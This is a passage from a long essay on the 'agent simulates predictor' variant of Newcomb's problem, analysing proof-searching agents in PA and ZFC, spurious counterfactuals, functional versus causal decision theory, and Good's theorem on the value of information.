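Both halves of this reasoning use only the record of the predictor's run and the soundness of PA, which ZFC can handle in a short proof. The predictor therefore finds a ZFC proof that *A* = 2 and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. This proves the fourth step of Drescher's argument, that a weaker predictor can foresee what the agent will do without running it.

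One search in this model is finite and the other infinite, which makes proof lengths awkward to track. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gives a tidier version in which both parties have oracles. This version replaces PA with PA plus every true statement of the form "for every number *n*, φ(*n*)", where a finite calculation can check φ for any given *n*. One such statement is that PA is consistent, meaning that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. The extended system settles every statement of this form, because the true ones are axioms and PA can refute a false one by checking a counterexample. It therefore also settles everything built from these statements with "and", "or" and "not". The lemma has to cover only the party that searches ZFC proofs, which is the agent in the first case and the predictor in the second.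 That party's output depends only on which ZFC proofs exist, and the absence of a given proof is a statement of the form above, so the extended system settles the output. Since ZFC also proves that the extended system is sound, the lemma carries over, and so do both results.

Infinite searches are not essential either. Slepnev's own 2011 model of ASP also gives the agent and the predictor each an advantage the other lacks. In a version with two finite searches, the agent looks through PA proofs up to length *M* and performs the act with the highest proven payoff. The predictor's limit *N* is far smaller than *M*, but its axioms include the statement that PA is consistent.

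Let *X* be the amount in the opaque box. The agent's search is long enough to cover the record of the predictor's run, so the agent proves that one-boxing pays *X* and that two-boxing pays *X* + 1,000. It would one-box only if it also proved that one-boxing pays some larger amount. The two proofs about one-boxing would then imply that the agent does not one-box, while the record of its own run would show that it does. PA would be inconsistent, which the predictor's extra axiom rules out. So the predictor concludes, without following the agent's long search, that the agent will take both boxes. This proof can fit within the limit *N* because the number *M* takes only a few symbols to write.

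### Why PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing

Slepnev's 2011 agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $0, and the PA agent with unlimited search proves the same two statements. Consider two statements about the act it rejects:

- If *A* = 1, then *U* = 0.
- If *A* = 1, then *U* = 1,000,000.

The agent two-boxes, so "*A* = 1" is false and both statements are true. PA proves that one-boxing pays $0, because it proves that the box is empty, but it does not prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it did, the two statements together would imply that the agent does not one-box, and PA could then prove that one-boxing pays any amount. The agent would have found a proof of a large payoff for one-boxing and one-boxed, so PA would have proved something false.

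PA therefore cannot prove which act this agent will choose, although ZFC can. Both statements follow immediately from a ZFC proof that *A* = 2, and neither is a reason to prefer one act to the other. The agent compares payoffs in PA, where only the damaging statement is provable.

Whether "if *A* = 1, then *U* = 0" is spurious depends on why the box is empty. The predictor left it empty because it had proved that the agent would not one-box. One can take this to mean that the statement is true only because the agent will take both boxes, which makes it spurious by definition. Someone who regards the contents of the box as fixed independently of the choice will call the statement a serious counterfactual and a good reason to two-box. PA's proof doesn't settle which reading is right, since it relies on the predictor's run and doesn't involve the agent's reasons for choosing.

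In this respect the statement differs from the one in the example with payoffs of 5 and 10, where only the agent's own decision to act on the bad estimate supported it. A proof search in a better order would have avoided that estimate. In ASP, the agent already searches from the highest payoff down, and it still loses. Slepnev's halting-oracle agent also protects against silly counterfactuals by immediately performing any act that it can prove it will not perform. That rule does not help here, because PA never proves that the agent will not one-box. A comment below *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* acknowledges that the approach had no good account of ASP, even though it handled the standard Newcomb's problem.

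### Searching power and confidence in the predictor

One can defend the losing agent's decision to two-box. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, and an inconsistent ZFC would prove both that the agent one-boxes and that it two-boxes. The contents of the box would then depend on which proof the predictor found first. An agent that reasons in PA cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the predictor is reliable, and two-boxing against a predictor of unknown reliability is reasonable.

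The defence is partly persuasive, but it doesn't explain the lopsided proofs. An agent with no information about the predictor's reliability shouldn't be able to prove what one-boxing would pay, but this agent can prove that it would pay nothing.

A more direct test is to give the agent the confidence it lacks and leave its searching power alone. The exchange of systems changes the axioms and the length of the search together, so comparing the two cases cannot show which of them causes the loss. A more general argument separates them. Suppose that:

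- the agent's axioms include PA and prove only truths about programs;
- the agent's search is long enough to cover the record of the predictor's run;
- the predictor fills the opaque box only after proving that the agent will one-box, and its axioms also prove only truths about programs.

If the box were full, the agent would prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and take both boxes. The predictor would then have proved something false, so the box is empty. The agent proves that it is empty and takes both boxes for $1,000.

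This argument sets no upper limit on the strength of the agent's axioms. An agent with unlimited search that reasons in ZFC can prove that a PA predictor is sound, yet it still gets $1,000. The lack of a proof that the predictor is reliable therefore cannot explain why the PA agent misses the million.

The relative strength of the axioms does affect why the predictor leaves the box empty. A ZFC predictor can infer that a PA agent will two-box, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. PA has no such proof for ZFC, so a PA predictor may reach no conclusion about a ZFC agent and leave the box empty by default, as the limited predictor does when it runs out of time. The agent's payoff is the same, but the forecast is no longer based on an understanding of the agent, so this is a weaker example of intelligence being correctly foreseen and punished.

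The remaining combination is an agent with weak axioms and a short search, facing a ZFC predictor with unlimited search. Suppose first that the predictor looks only for a proof of one-boxing and fills the box if it finds one. To show that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, the agent need only prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will find a proof that it does. This direction of the lemma relies on checking a record, so PA can prove it without assuming that ZFC is sound. There is no proof of a higher payoff, so the agent takes one box and gets the million.

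The answer is less certain if the predictor looks for proofs of both one-boxing and two-boxing and stops at the first one it finds. The agent then has to prove that the predictor won't find a proof of two-boxing first. The obvious way is to prove that the predictor's axioms, ZFC, are consistent, but PA cannot prove this. An agent that reasons in PA and finds no other proof may therefore take both boxes and lose the million.

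| Agent | Predictor | Can the agent prove the predictor's axioms sound? | Can the agent compute the forecast? | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search | Yes | No | $1,000,000 |
| PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | No | Yes | $1,000 |
| ZFC, unlimited search | PA, limited search | Yes | Yes | $1,000 |
| PA, limited search | ZFC, unlimited search | No | No | $1,000,000 if the predictor looks only for a proof of one-boxing; otherwise uncertain |

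Both agents that can compute the forecast get $1,000, whatever they can prove about the predictor's axioms. Confidence in those axioms matters only to an agent that cannot compute the forecast and needs another way to connect the forecast with its choice.

The theorem covers agents that perform whichever act has the highest proven payoff. It does not cover a program like the patient one-boxer, which returns 1 whatever it has calculated and gets the million from the same ZFC predictor if *N* is large enough for the predictor to prove that the program returns 1. The PA agent loses because its decision rule gives full weight to a proof that the box is empty, whether the box is empty for reasons unrelated to the agent or because the predictor worked out what the agent would do.

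## Does simulating the predictor remove the dependence?

In ASP, an agent that has computed the forecast treats it as settled and takes both boxes. This is a mistake if the forecast still depends on the agent's choice after the agent knows it, but not otherwise.

### The predictor as a rock

Suppose somebody paints "two boxes" on a rock and leaves the opaque box empty. The rock correctly predicts any agent that takes both boxes, but nobody would give up $1,000 because of it. The LessWrong critic who compared the predictor to a rock thought ASP was no different, because the problem's description stipulates the prediction and the agent then gets the blame for the result.

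The critic also rejected the comparison between agents. The quick agent faces a full box and the simulating agent an empty one, so on this view their problems are unrelated, and one agent's success doesn't show what the other should do. Someone who lists many problems, each with its own agent, may treat them as if a single agent could move between them by choosing differently. The critic called this error "explicit dependence bias".

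But in ASP the predictor reaches its forecast by reasoning about the agent's rule, so the forecast is not a stipulation. If the patient one-boxer replaced the simulating agent, the predictor would change its forecast, whereas words on a rock would stay the same. The forecast therefore depends on what the agent is like. This doesn't show that it depends on what the agent chooses, since an agent choosing between two acts cannot exchange its program for another.

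The critic is right under UDT's definition of "depend", set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. ASP's predictor never calls the agent's algorithm S, and S can work out what the predictor returns without first determining its own output. Drescher conceded this but denied that UDT could be used to justify its own definition.

Drescher had already found a weak point in that definition. Whoever writes the world program decides which computations share the symbol S. For a problem with transparent boxes, he wrote an alternative world program in which the predictor examines a constant, S1, while the agent runs S. Even if S and S1 are the same program, supposing that S has a different output does not change S1, so the agent two-boxes, as a causal theorist would. He thought the version with one shared symbol was correct, but objected that UDT did not explain why and so presupposed an answer to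 the question it was meant to settle.

### Knowing a value without being independent of it

In Yudkowsky's example, two calculators, one of them in Mongolia, compute 678 × 987. An observer who reads the Mongolian calculator's screen learns the product, but what both calculators display still depends on it. Similarly, an agent that computes the predictor's forecast learns that it is "two boxes", but the predictor still made that forecast by working out what the agent's rule selects.

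Whether this affects the choice depends on how the agent interprets "if". Under conditional probability, certainty about the forecast makes *g* zero. An intervention, however, can change a variable even when its actual value is certain. Someone who is sure that a lamp is off can still work out that pressing the switch would light it. Similarly, if FDT's graph has an arrow from the agent's decision function to the forecast, then supposing the output "one box" changes the forecast to "one box", even if the agent is certain that the actual forecast is "two boxes". With an infallible predictor, *g* is then 1, and the FDT agent takes one box. Without the arrow, *g* is zero and it takes both. An FDT agent's choice in ASP therefore depends on whether the graph has this arrow, which the critic disputes, and not on computing power alone.

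An agent that trusts the predictor also learns its own choice by computing the forecast. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that people routinely decide matters when they are already certain how they will turn out, though some philosophers have thought this impossible. She distinguishes being certain of an outcome from thinking it impervious to one's decisions. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness that no decision of hers can affect. That outcome is uncertain, but deciding about it is pointless because it is impervious. Someone who is sure that she will marry her partner is certain of the outcome only because she is certain of her decision, so the outcome is not impervious and deciding is not pointless.

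Hieronymi uses an example of testimony to answer the objection that such a person has really decided already. A woman's close friend is confident that she will adopt a child, and the woman believes the friend, but she has not yet come to see the reasons as the friend expects she will. She still has to weigh them, and her confidence in the prediction does not stop her from doing so.

This removes one objection to ASP, that an agent which knows the forecast has nothing left to decide. It also clarifies where CDT and FDT disagree. A CDT agent that simulates the predictor would be certain that the box is empty and would think its contents are impervious to its choice. An FDT agent with the arrow in its graph would be just as certain, but would deny that the contents are impervious. Hieronymi's distinction doesn't settle which of them is right about a box that someone filled yesterday.

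One part of her account is also harder to apply to these agents. She holds that a person can settle whether to act without considering, in any robust sense, a future in which they don't act. But an agent that compares expected payoffs needs an expected payoff for the option it will reject. If the agent is certain of its choice, that payoff is either undefined or open to spurious counterfactuals.

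### When the agent can see the money

An agent can also know the prediction without computing anything, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In the rules that Drescher gave in his book *Good and Real*, the predictor decides whether to fill the large box by simulating the agent's response to a full one, even if the real box will turn out to be empty. Each of the four possible rules then has one definite result:

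| Choice on seeing a full box | Choice on seeing an empty box | What the predictor does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | Two boxes | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| One box | One box | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | Leaves it empty | $0 |

The agent in the bottom row takes one box and finds it empty, but the predictor has made no mistake, because it never forecast what the agent would do with an empty box. In ASP the predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice, so the same reaction would make either forecast wrong.

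This version is a problem for the rock argument. The agent knows the contents of the box as surely as the simulating agent does, but the predictor is not like a rock, because it ran the agent to get its answer. Anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind here has rejected the inference from "I know the prediction" to "the prediction does not depend on me". They might still two-box in ASP, but their reason would have to be that ASP's predictor never ran the agent. A CDT agent takes both boxes in each problem, so this objection does not affect it.

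Drescher goes further, arguing that in a version with two simulations and a coin toss, an agent should leave the $1,000 even when the large box is empty, for the sake of the larger reward it would have got if the coin had landed the other way. ASP has no coin toss. The predictor's program has only one possible output, which the agent has proved, so this defence would have to appeal to an arithmetically impossible outcome.

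A theory can also treat too much as depending on the agent's choice. In a variant that Drescher used against timeless decision theory, the predictor considers two statements: that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, and that a certain digit of π is 0. It fills the box if exactly one of them is true. An agent that sees the million therefore knows that exactly one is true. If it keeps that knowledge fixed and supposes that it takes both boxes, it must conclude that the digit is 0. The theory's test for dependence allowed this inference, so it treated the digit as depending on the agent's choice and the box as full either way. It therefore recommended taking both boxes, which Drescher thought plainly wrong. If the digit is held fixed instead, supposing that the agent takes both boxes implies that the box is empty.

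The agent goes wrong here by holding fixed what it knows about the box and adjusting everything else to fit. The simulating agent in ASP does much the same. It holds fixed that the box is empty, so when it supposes that it takes one box, it gives up the assumption that the predictor is accurate.

### Does the problem contradict itself?

A commenter on LessWrong objected that ASP assumes the predictor both does and does not predict correctly. We assume that the predictor foresees the agent's choice when we work out what is in the box, but when we work out what the agent does, we assume that the simulated predictor returns the same forecast whatever the agent decides.

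The predictor can be right even though the agent holds the forecast fixed. The prediction is correct because the forecast is "two boxes" and the agent takes two boxes. Holding the forecast fixed only concerns what the forecast would have been if the agent had taken one box instead. Similarly, a forecast of rain can be correct on a wet day even though it would have been wrong if the day had stayed dry. The proof-searching programs are a complete example of a correct predictor and an agent that holds the forecast fixed.

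A contradiction does follow from the stronger assumption that the predictor would have been right whichever option the agent took, because the forecast would then have to differ between the two options. Drescher's argument doesn't need this assumption, but many readers make it anyway, because the case for one-boxing in the ordinary problem depends on something like it. The commenter noticed that the simulating agent drops it halfway through.

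Nate Soares, who co-developed FDT, has defended the stronger assumption. He thinks a problem is badly defined if it specifies what an agent will choose but not what happens if the agent chooses otherwise. His example is a choice between a cookie and a bonk on the head, where you are told that you will choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would contradict the description, so the description doesn't determine what you would then get. When a predictor is involved, Soares splits the problem into two cases. If the predictor is wrong, everyone agrees that the agent should take the extra money. If it is right, an agent that imagines one-boxing should not also imagine an empty box.

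Applied to ASP, this makes one-boxing worth $1,000,000 in the only case that matters when the predictor is known to be sound. But the description of ASP also covers the other outcome. The predictor's program fixes the contents of the opaque box, and an agent that took only that box would find it empty. Soares accepts that an opponent may call his suppositions false about the world, but he rejects the charge that his agent knowingly gives up money, because on his account the outcome with the extra money was never available.

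### Doing the opposite

An agent that can compute the forecast of its action could decide to falsify it. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) starts with an imaginary predictor that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. A program could run this predictor on itself, then run forever if the forecast is "stops" and stop if the forecast is "runs forever". The forecast would be wrong, so no such predictor can exist. The same trick, which Nesov calls the diagonal step, works against a more limited predictor if the agent has enough computing power to finish running that predictor.

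Simulating the predictor does not make the agent in ASP unpredictable. When the forecast is "two boxes", the agent has no reason to contradict it, because one-boxing would pay nothing.

Even against an agent that does contradict forecasts, a predictor can avoid making false ones by forecasting only what it can prove. A proof that the agent will one-box would lead the agent to two-box, so a sound predictor cannot have such a proof. For the same reason, it cannot have a proof that the agent will two-box. As Nesov points out, this makes the forecasts impossible rather than wrong. If the predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever it has no proof, the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable.

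Nesov tries to use the diagonal step to the agent's advantage. To choose, an agent needs to know what would happen *if* it one-boxed and *if* it two-boxed. It doesn't need to know what will happen whatever it does, and in ASP that knowledge lowers its payoff. So he adds a rule that for the first *M* steps of its search, the agent checks whether it can establish that the predictor expects one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it can. If the agent did establish this, a sound predictor would have been wrong to fill the box, so the agent can be sure that it will not establish within *M* steps that the box is full. It may still find a proof that *if* it one-boxes, the box is full, and it acts on that proof as soon as it finds it.

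Wei Dai objected that an agent which searches far enough must find the forecast, because a record of the predictor's run proves what the forecast is. Nesov replied that the agent never searches that far, because *M* is very small compared with what the agent could do, and the agent decides before it has simulated the predictor. The diagonal step therefore preserves the dependence only for an agent that leaves most of its power unused. Nesov called it an open problem to prove that both parties end up one-boxing, and Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable to itself.

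A problem can also be built to defeat the agent in the same way. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes *n* closed boxes and a predictor that knows how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each one. The predictor puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/*n*. At least one such box exists, because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent can work out which box has the prize, but by its own estimate it will choose a different one with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 90% with ten boxes. So no decision method can guarantee that the agent takes the act that looks best to it in every problem.

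### Which part of the agent does the prediction depend on?

The predictor in ASP examines very little of the agent. Soares describes such cases by distinguishing himself, "in all my detailed glory", from the simple procedure by which he decides: "I'm a longer calculation than The Algorithm." He imagines somebody who uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, Soares checks whether 1331 is prime, and his calculation includes the same division by 7. It would be odd to say that his longer calculation, rather than the division they share, was responsible for the bet.

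On this view, Soares's decision procedure, rather than Soares himself, controls what a predictor did in the past, because the predictor also worked through that procedure. A predictor could know whether he will take one box without knowing what picture he would draw if asked.

In the simulating agent, the corresponding part is the rule of taking whichever option pays more once the forecast is known. Speeding up the simulation or rearranging the agent's memory doesn't change the forecast, but replacing the end of the rule with "take one box" does. So the forecast depends on the rule, and the simulation only supplies the rule's input.

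This explains why the opposing views of ASP both seem reasonable. Supposing that the agent takes one box doesn't specify why it does so. If it slipped at the very end of its run, the predictor's short reasoning would have missed the slip, and the box would still be empty. If it followed a different rule, the predictor would have found that it one-boxes and filled the box. The rock argument relies on a slip, while Soares has a different rule in mind. His reading fits better with the idea that the agent is choosing rather than malfunctioning.

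On his reading, however, the agent benefits from the dependence only if it considers which rule would do best across both forecasts, and ASP's agent never does.

Drescher was wary of identifying an agent with the computation it shares with others. If he and Yudkowsky played a prisoner's dilemma, he wrote, their shared computation would be too abstract to include his preference for his own points over Yudkowsky's. He would rather keep thinking of himself as one physical agent and conclude that if he cooperates, Yudkowsky does too. The same caution applies to ASP, where the shared computation leaves out the agent's knowledge of the forecast.

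### What the predictor has to know

Anyone who measures dependence by conditional probability can avoid these questions about parts. Hoang works out how much a predictor has to know about a player before one-boxing is the better choice. His predictor uses its data to calculate a probability ω that the player will one-box, then fills the opaque box with probability ω. It has all the player's data and perhaps more, and both start from the same prior probabilities. The player's own probability of one-boxing is *p*, strictly between 0 and 1, and σ² is the variance the player expects in ω. Then:

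- P(full, given one-boxing) = *p* + σ²/*p*
- P(full, given two-boxing) = *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is *g* for this player. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing when *g* is 0.001 or more.

The variance σ² measures how much the player expects the predictor's extra data to reveal. If the predictor has no extra data, its probability is *p*, σ² is zero, and the player should take both boxes. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the player thinks the predictor's probability is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55. Then σ² is 0.0025 and *g* is 0.01, ten times the minimum needed for one-boxing. With 0.49 and 0.51, *g* falls to 0.0004 and two-boxing is better. If the player expects the predictor's probability to be close to 0 or 1, *g* is close to 1.

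Hoang comes closest to ASP when he considers a player who has all the predictor's data and more. Such a player can calculate ω. If the predictor fills the box whenever ω is at least one half, the player knows what is in it and prefers to take both boxes. The player also prefers both boxes if a coin toss decides the contents and the player thinks the toss is independent of the choice.

This supports the simulating agent's reasoning, but only for an agent that measures dependence by conditional probability. Hoang's setup also doesn't match ASP exactly, because his players have different data. An ideal Bayesian draws every consequence of its data at once, whereas the quick agent and the simulating agent could have the same data and differ only in how much they work out from it. Hoang notes that limits on computation create a further kind of uncertainty, and he leaves its effect on Newcomb's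 problem open.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

Neal's argument for one-boxing requires only that the agent assign some probability to being the predictor's simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far the idea generalises.

The method can handle unreliable predictors. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability 0.75 for one-boxers and 0.25 for two-boxers. Cooper and colleagues model this as a predictor that tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. The agent might then assign probability 1/4 or 1/3 to being the simulation, depending on how it should reason about copies of itself, which is disputed. A CDT agent one-boxes in either case.

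*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb’s problem* mentions the possibility that an agent facing transparent boxes is inside the predictor's simulation. Under Drescher's rules, the simulated agent also sees a million, so an agent can't tell from seeing the money whether it is the simulated agent or the real one.

An agent that has computed the forecast can tell that it is not in the predictor's simulation, at least if the predictor runs the agent from the beginning. The predictor with the million-step limit ran the agent for at most 100,000 steps, so an agent that counts its steps knows at step 100,001 that it is not in that simulation. By the time the simulating agent has the forecast, it is sure that it is the original, and it has no causal reason to leave the $1,000. The argument could have influenced it only during its first 100,000 steps, when it did not yet know the forecast.

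Instead of running the agent from the beginning, the predictor could set up a copy whose memory already contains the result of a long calculation, and run only the last few steps. One such copy would "remember" a forecast of one-boxing and another a forecast of two-boxing. These two short simulations would carry out the predictor's two-case reasoning. An agent that remembered a billion steps of calculation could not then infer that they had taken place. If its choice as a copy could cause the predictor to fill the box, a probability above 1 in 1,001 of being that copy would be enough to favor one-boxing.

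So the simulation approach can still work in ASP, but only if the agent doubts that it performed the calculation it remembers. Drescher's agent deduces the forecast with certainty and has no such doubt.

To keep the approach without literal simulations, Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent should identify with anything it expects to act exactly as it does, including a prediction in the predictor's mind. That is a large step when the prediction is a short proof that skips a calculation the agent has just completed. Their formal results also don't apply to a predictor that fills the box only after proving that the agent will one-box. The results require the predictor's response to vary continuously with the agent's probability of one-boxing, but this predictor's response jumps from "empty" to "full" when that probability reaches 1.

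The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects the idea that the player might be the simulation. It stipulates that the simulated algorithm is not conscious and concludes that a conscious player knows she is not it. This stipulation would defeat Neal's version of the idea, which assumes that a good enough simulation of a person is conscious. It matters less for an unconscious program, which can't use consciousness to tell itself from a copy.

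### When do two systems compute the same function?

Subjunctive dependence requires the predictor to compute the agent's decision function, or something close enough to it. Drescher thought the earliest versions of this idea left a great deal of latitude in deciding which computations are equivalent. UDT counts computations as logically equivalent, even if they use different hardware and algorithms, provided that their answers correspond under some mapping of inputs to inputs and outputs to outputs. Drescher saw a need for a rule about which mappings are allowed, and he thought the problem was worse for systems that are only approximately alike.

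MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects more generally that there is no fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical process implements. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that works identically but puts a minus sign in front of every result. The foreign calculator computes the same function if its users treat the sign as decoration, but a different function if they read it as we do. FDT's advice would then depend on a convention of notation.

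*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that FDT only needs the two machines to compute the same thing up to relabelling, so nothing has to settle what the minus sign means. The machines meet this condition because adding or removing the sign turns one's outputs into the other's. Others have answered that the foreign machine works out the ordinary sum as one of its steps, so if 2 + 2 were 5, it would show −5. I think both replies are enough for the calculators, because the machines' outputs match, apart from the sign, for every sum anyone could enter.

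ASP has much less structure for relabelling to use, because the agent faces one problem and returns one of two answers. With a single input, anything that shows "two boxes" matches an agent that two-boxes, including the painted rock. To distinguish the predictor from the rock, we have to look at many agents and check whether the forecast changes with their rules. It does, which is good evidence that the predictor is sensitive to something in each agent. This doesn't show whether that something is the decision function or a feature that usually goes with it.

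The problem is worse for systems that are merely similar. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether a change in one person's algorithm would also change her brother's, or that of an almost exact copy. Any answer needs a theory of counterpossibles. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* treats the lack of one as a challenge to FDT, separate from its counterintuitive advice. A defender can say that the graph represents the agent's beliefs, as probabilities do, and that no outside fact has to determine it. But then two agents with the same evidence about the predictor could draw different graphs and make opposite choices in ASP, without either being mistaken.

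The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that an agent could avoid supposing false mathematics by supposing instead that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in the present problem. Such agents are possible, so the supposition contradicts no theorem. In ASP, the agent would ask what the predictor would have forecast for a program that computes the forecast and then takes one box anyway. The simulating agent has enough computing power to work this out from the predictor's program. The forecast is "one box", so the opaque box is full. The agent can know this and also know that its own box is empty, because the two facts concern different programs.

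## Should more intelligence ever make an agent worse off?

In the example with the million-step predictor, an agent with a billion computing steps gets $1,000 and an agent with a thousand steps gets $1,000,000. Many readers suspect a mistake, because the stronger agent can do everything the weaker one can.

### The imitation argument

The simulating agent could run the quick agent's program, return its output, and leave the rest of its billion steps unused. A stronger agent can run every program that a weaker agent can, so its best available payoff cannot be lower. If it gets less than the weaker agent, it has misused its power, and a decision theory that recommends the misuse must be wrong.

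This is true of the programs. The patient one-boxer runs for two million steps and still gets the million from a predictor that infers its choice. But the predictor fills the box based on what the agent will do, and an agent that could imitate a weaker one might not do so.

Suppose a billion-step agent hands control to the quick agent's program at the first step and never takes it back. The predictor sees the program return "one box" and fills the opaque box, so the agent gets $1,000,000. Now suppose the agent instead treats the program's answer as provisional and uses the remaining steps to check whether another answer would pay more. The check includes running the predictor, so this agent loses the million for the same reason as the simulating agent.

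Imitating most of the time can be worse than not imitating at all. Suppose the agent gives the quick agent's answer with probability 99% and takes both boxes otherwise. A predictor that fills the box only after proving that the agent will one-box can't prove it here, so it leaves the box empty. The agent usually takes only that box, and its average payoff is $10.

The predictor must also be able to recognise an imitator. If it knew the agent's computing budget but not its program, it might assume that any agent with a billion steps would compute the forecast and take both boxes. A faithful imitator would then take one box and get nothing. But the predictor only has to do slightly better than chance. Suppose it tells imitators from two-boxers with accuracy *p* and fills the box for those it takes to be imitators. An agent that could choose in advance which to be would do better as an imitator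 whenever *p* is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in the standard problem.

The simulating agent can imitate the quick agent up to its last step. But once it has seen a forecast of two-boxing, imitating the quick agent means taking only an empty box, and its rule is to take whichever option pays more. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a related result about agents that hold a set of probability distributions and judge each plan by the worst of them. Free information cannot lower the value such an agent can guarantee itself if it may choose a plan that ignores the information. If it has to act on what it learns, free information can make it worse off. In ASP, the simulating agent needs the plan "take one box whatever the forecast is", which its rule excludes.

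### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Frank Ramsey had already sketched the result in an unpublished note, and that a 1931 paper by Hosiasson contains another early version. If the theorem applied to ASP, computing the forecast could not lower the agent's expected utility.

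Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum that wins or loses the bettor $1. Suppose a tipster forecasts a win half the time. The horse has a 70% chance of winning when he forecasts a win and a 10% chance when he forecasts a loss, so its overall chance is 40%. Without the tip, betting loses 20 cents on average, so the bettor does best not to bet. With the tip, she bets only when he forecasts a win. She earns 40 cents on average in those cases, which are half the total, so the tip is worth 20 cents. A useless tip would have left her no better or worse off.

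The general proof compares two quantities. Let P(*e*) be the probability that an observation gives result *e*, and let EU(*a* | *e*) be the expected utility of act *a* after that result.

- Choosing without the observation is worth max*ₐ* Σ*ₑ* P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*).
- Observing first is worth Σ*ₑ* P(*e*) × max*ₐ* EU(*a* | *e*).

In the first case, the agent must choose a single act for all results. In the second, it can choose the best act for each result. The second value cannot be lower than the first because, as in the imitation argument, an informed agent can always do what it would have done without the information.

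Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists the proof's assumptions. The agent must be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. The probabilities of the states must be the same whichever act the agent evaluates. Performing the experiment must not affect the state it tests. Skyrms illustrates a violation of this last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee also fails in games where actions alter the relative probabilities of the states.

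Skyrms extends the theorem beyond observations to what Good called "dynamic probability", where an agent's probabilities change just because it thinks. The theorem can then also cover an agent that learns the forecast by calculating it. The main requirement is that the agent trusts the process. If it supposes that thinking will leave it 90% confident of something, then under that supposition it must already be 90% confident of it. The simulating agent trusts its simulation in this way. But the extension fits ASP only loosely, because Skyrms assumes coherent probabilities, and an agent that has yet to work out the consequences of its own beliefs doesn't have them.

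ASP violates the condition that acquiring the information does not affect the state. Both formulas above assume this condition by using the same P(*e*). Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. If *q* were the same whether or not the agent computed the forecast, its best plan would be to take both boxes, worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 either way. Computing the forecast would then do no harm. But the predictor fills the box for the quick agent and leaves it empty for the simulating agent, and this change in *q* accounts for the whole loss.

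The effect of being able to compute the forecast depends on when the agent acquires that ability. An engineer deciding how many steps to give the agent can affect what goes in the box, because the predictor will examine the finished program. Once the predictor has filled the box, running the simulation cannot change its contents, so a CDT agent would regard the simulation as harmless. On a causal reading, then, Good's theorem covers the agent's decision to run the simulation in front of the boxes, but not the engineer's earlier decision about how many steps to allow.

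Wheeler describes Bayesian lore according to which apparent exceptions to the theorem always involve a hidden cost of learning. In ASP, the lost million can be counted as the cost of being an agent that will compute the forecast. The theorem then holds, but only if extra computing power can cost far more than the time and electricity it uses.

The theorem can fail even without a predictor. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one position on either side, so if the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the position is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, she gives each bet a 50% chance of winning and buys neither. If she looks, she gives the losing bet a two-thirds chance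 of winning, because two of the three possible positions are even when the hand is at an odd position, and odd when it is at an even one. She therefore buys the losing bet and loses 60 cents, wherever the hand points.

The glance harms her because she cannot tell exactly what evidence she has received, whereas the simulating agent knows exactly what the forecast is. But Ahmed and Salow's advice is still relevant to ASP. They argue that looking first is rational only when it is a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. The simulating agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast is, so computing the forecast does not serve that purpose.

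### A free look inside the box

Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem fails for EDT. Before the agent chooses, the experimenter offers it a free look inside the opaque box and warns that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

If the EDT agent declines, it takes one box and expects $990,000. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. It can work this out before deciding whether to look, and the predictor has probably worked it out too. So the agent's expected payoff from looking is

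0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

| | EDT agent's choice | Probability of a full box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the look | One box | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Looks | Two boxes, whatever it sees | 0.01 | $11,000 |

Looking gains the agent the $1,000 in the transparent box but lowers the probability of the million by 98 percentage points, for a net expected loss of $979,000. The EDT agent therefore refuses to look. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when the boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold. In this example, any price below $979,000 would seem worth paying.

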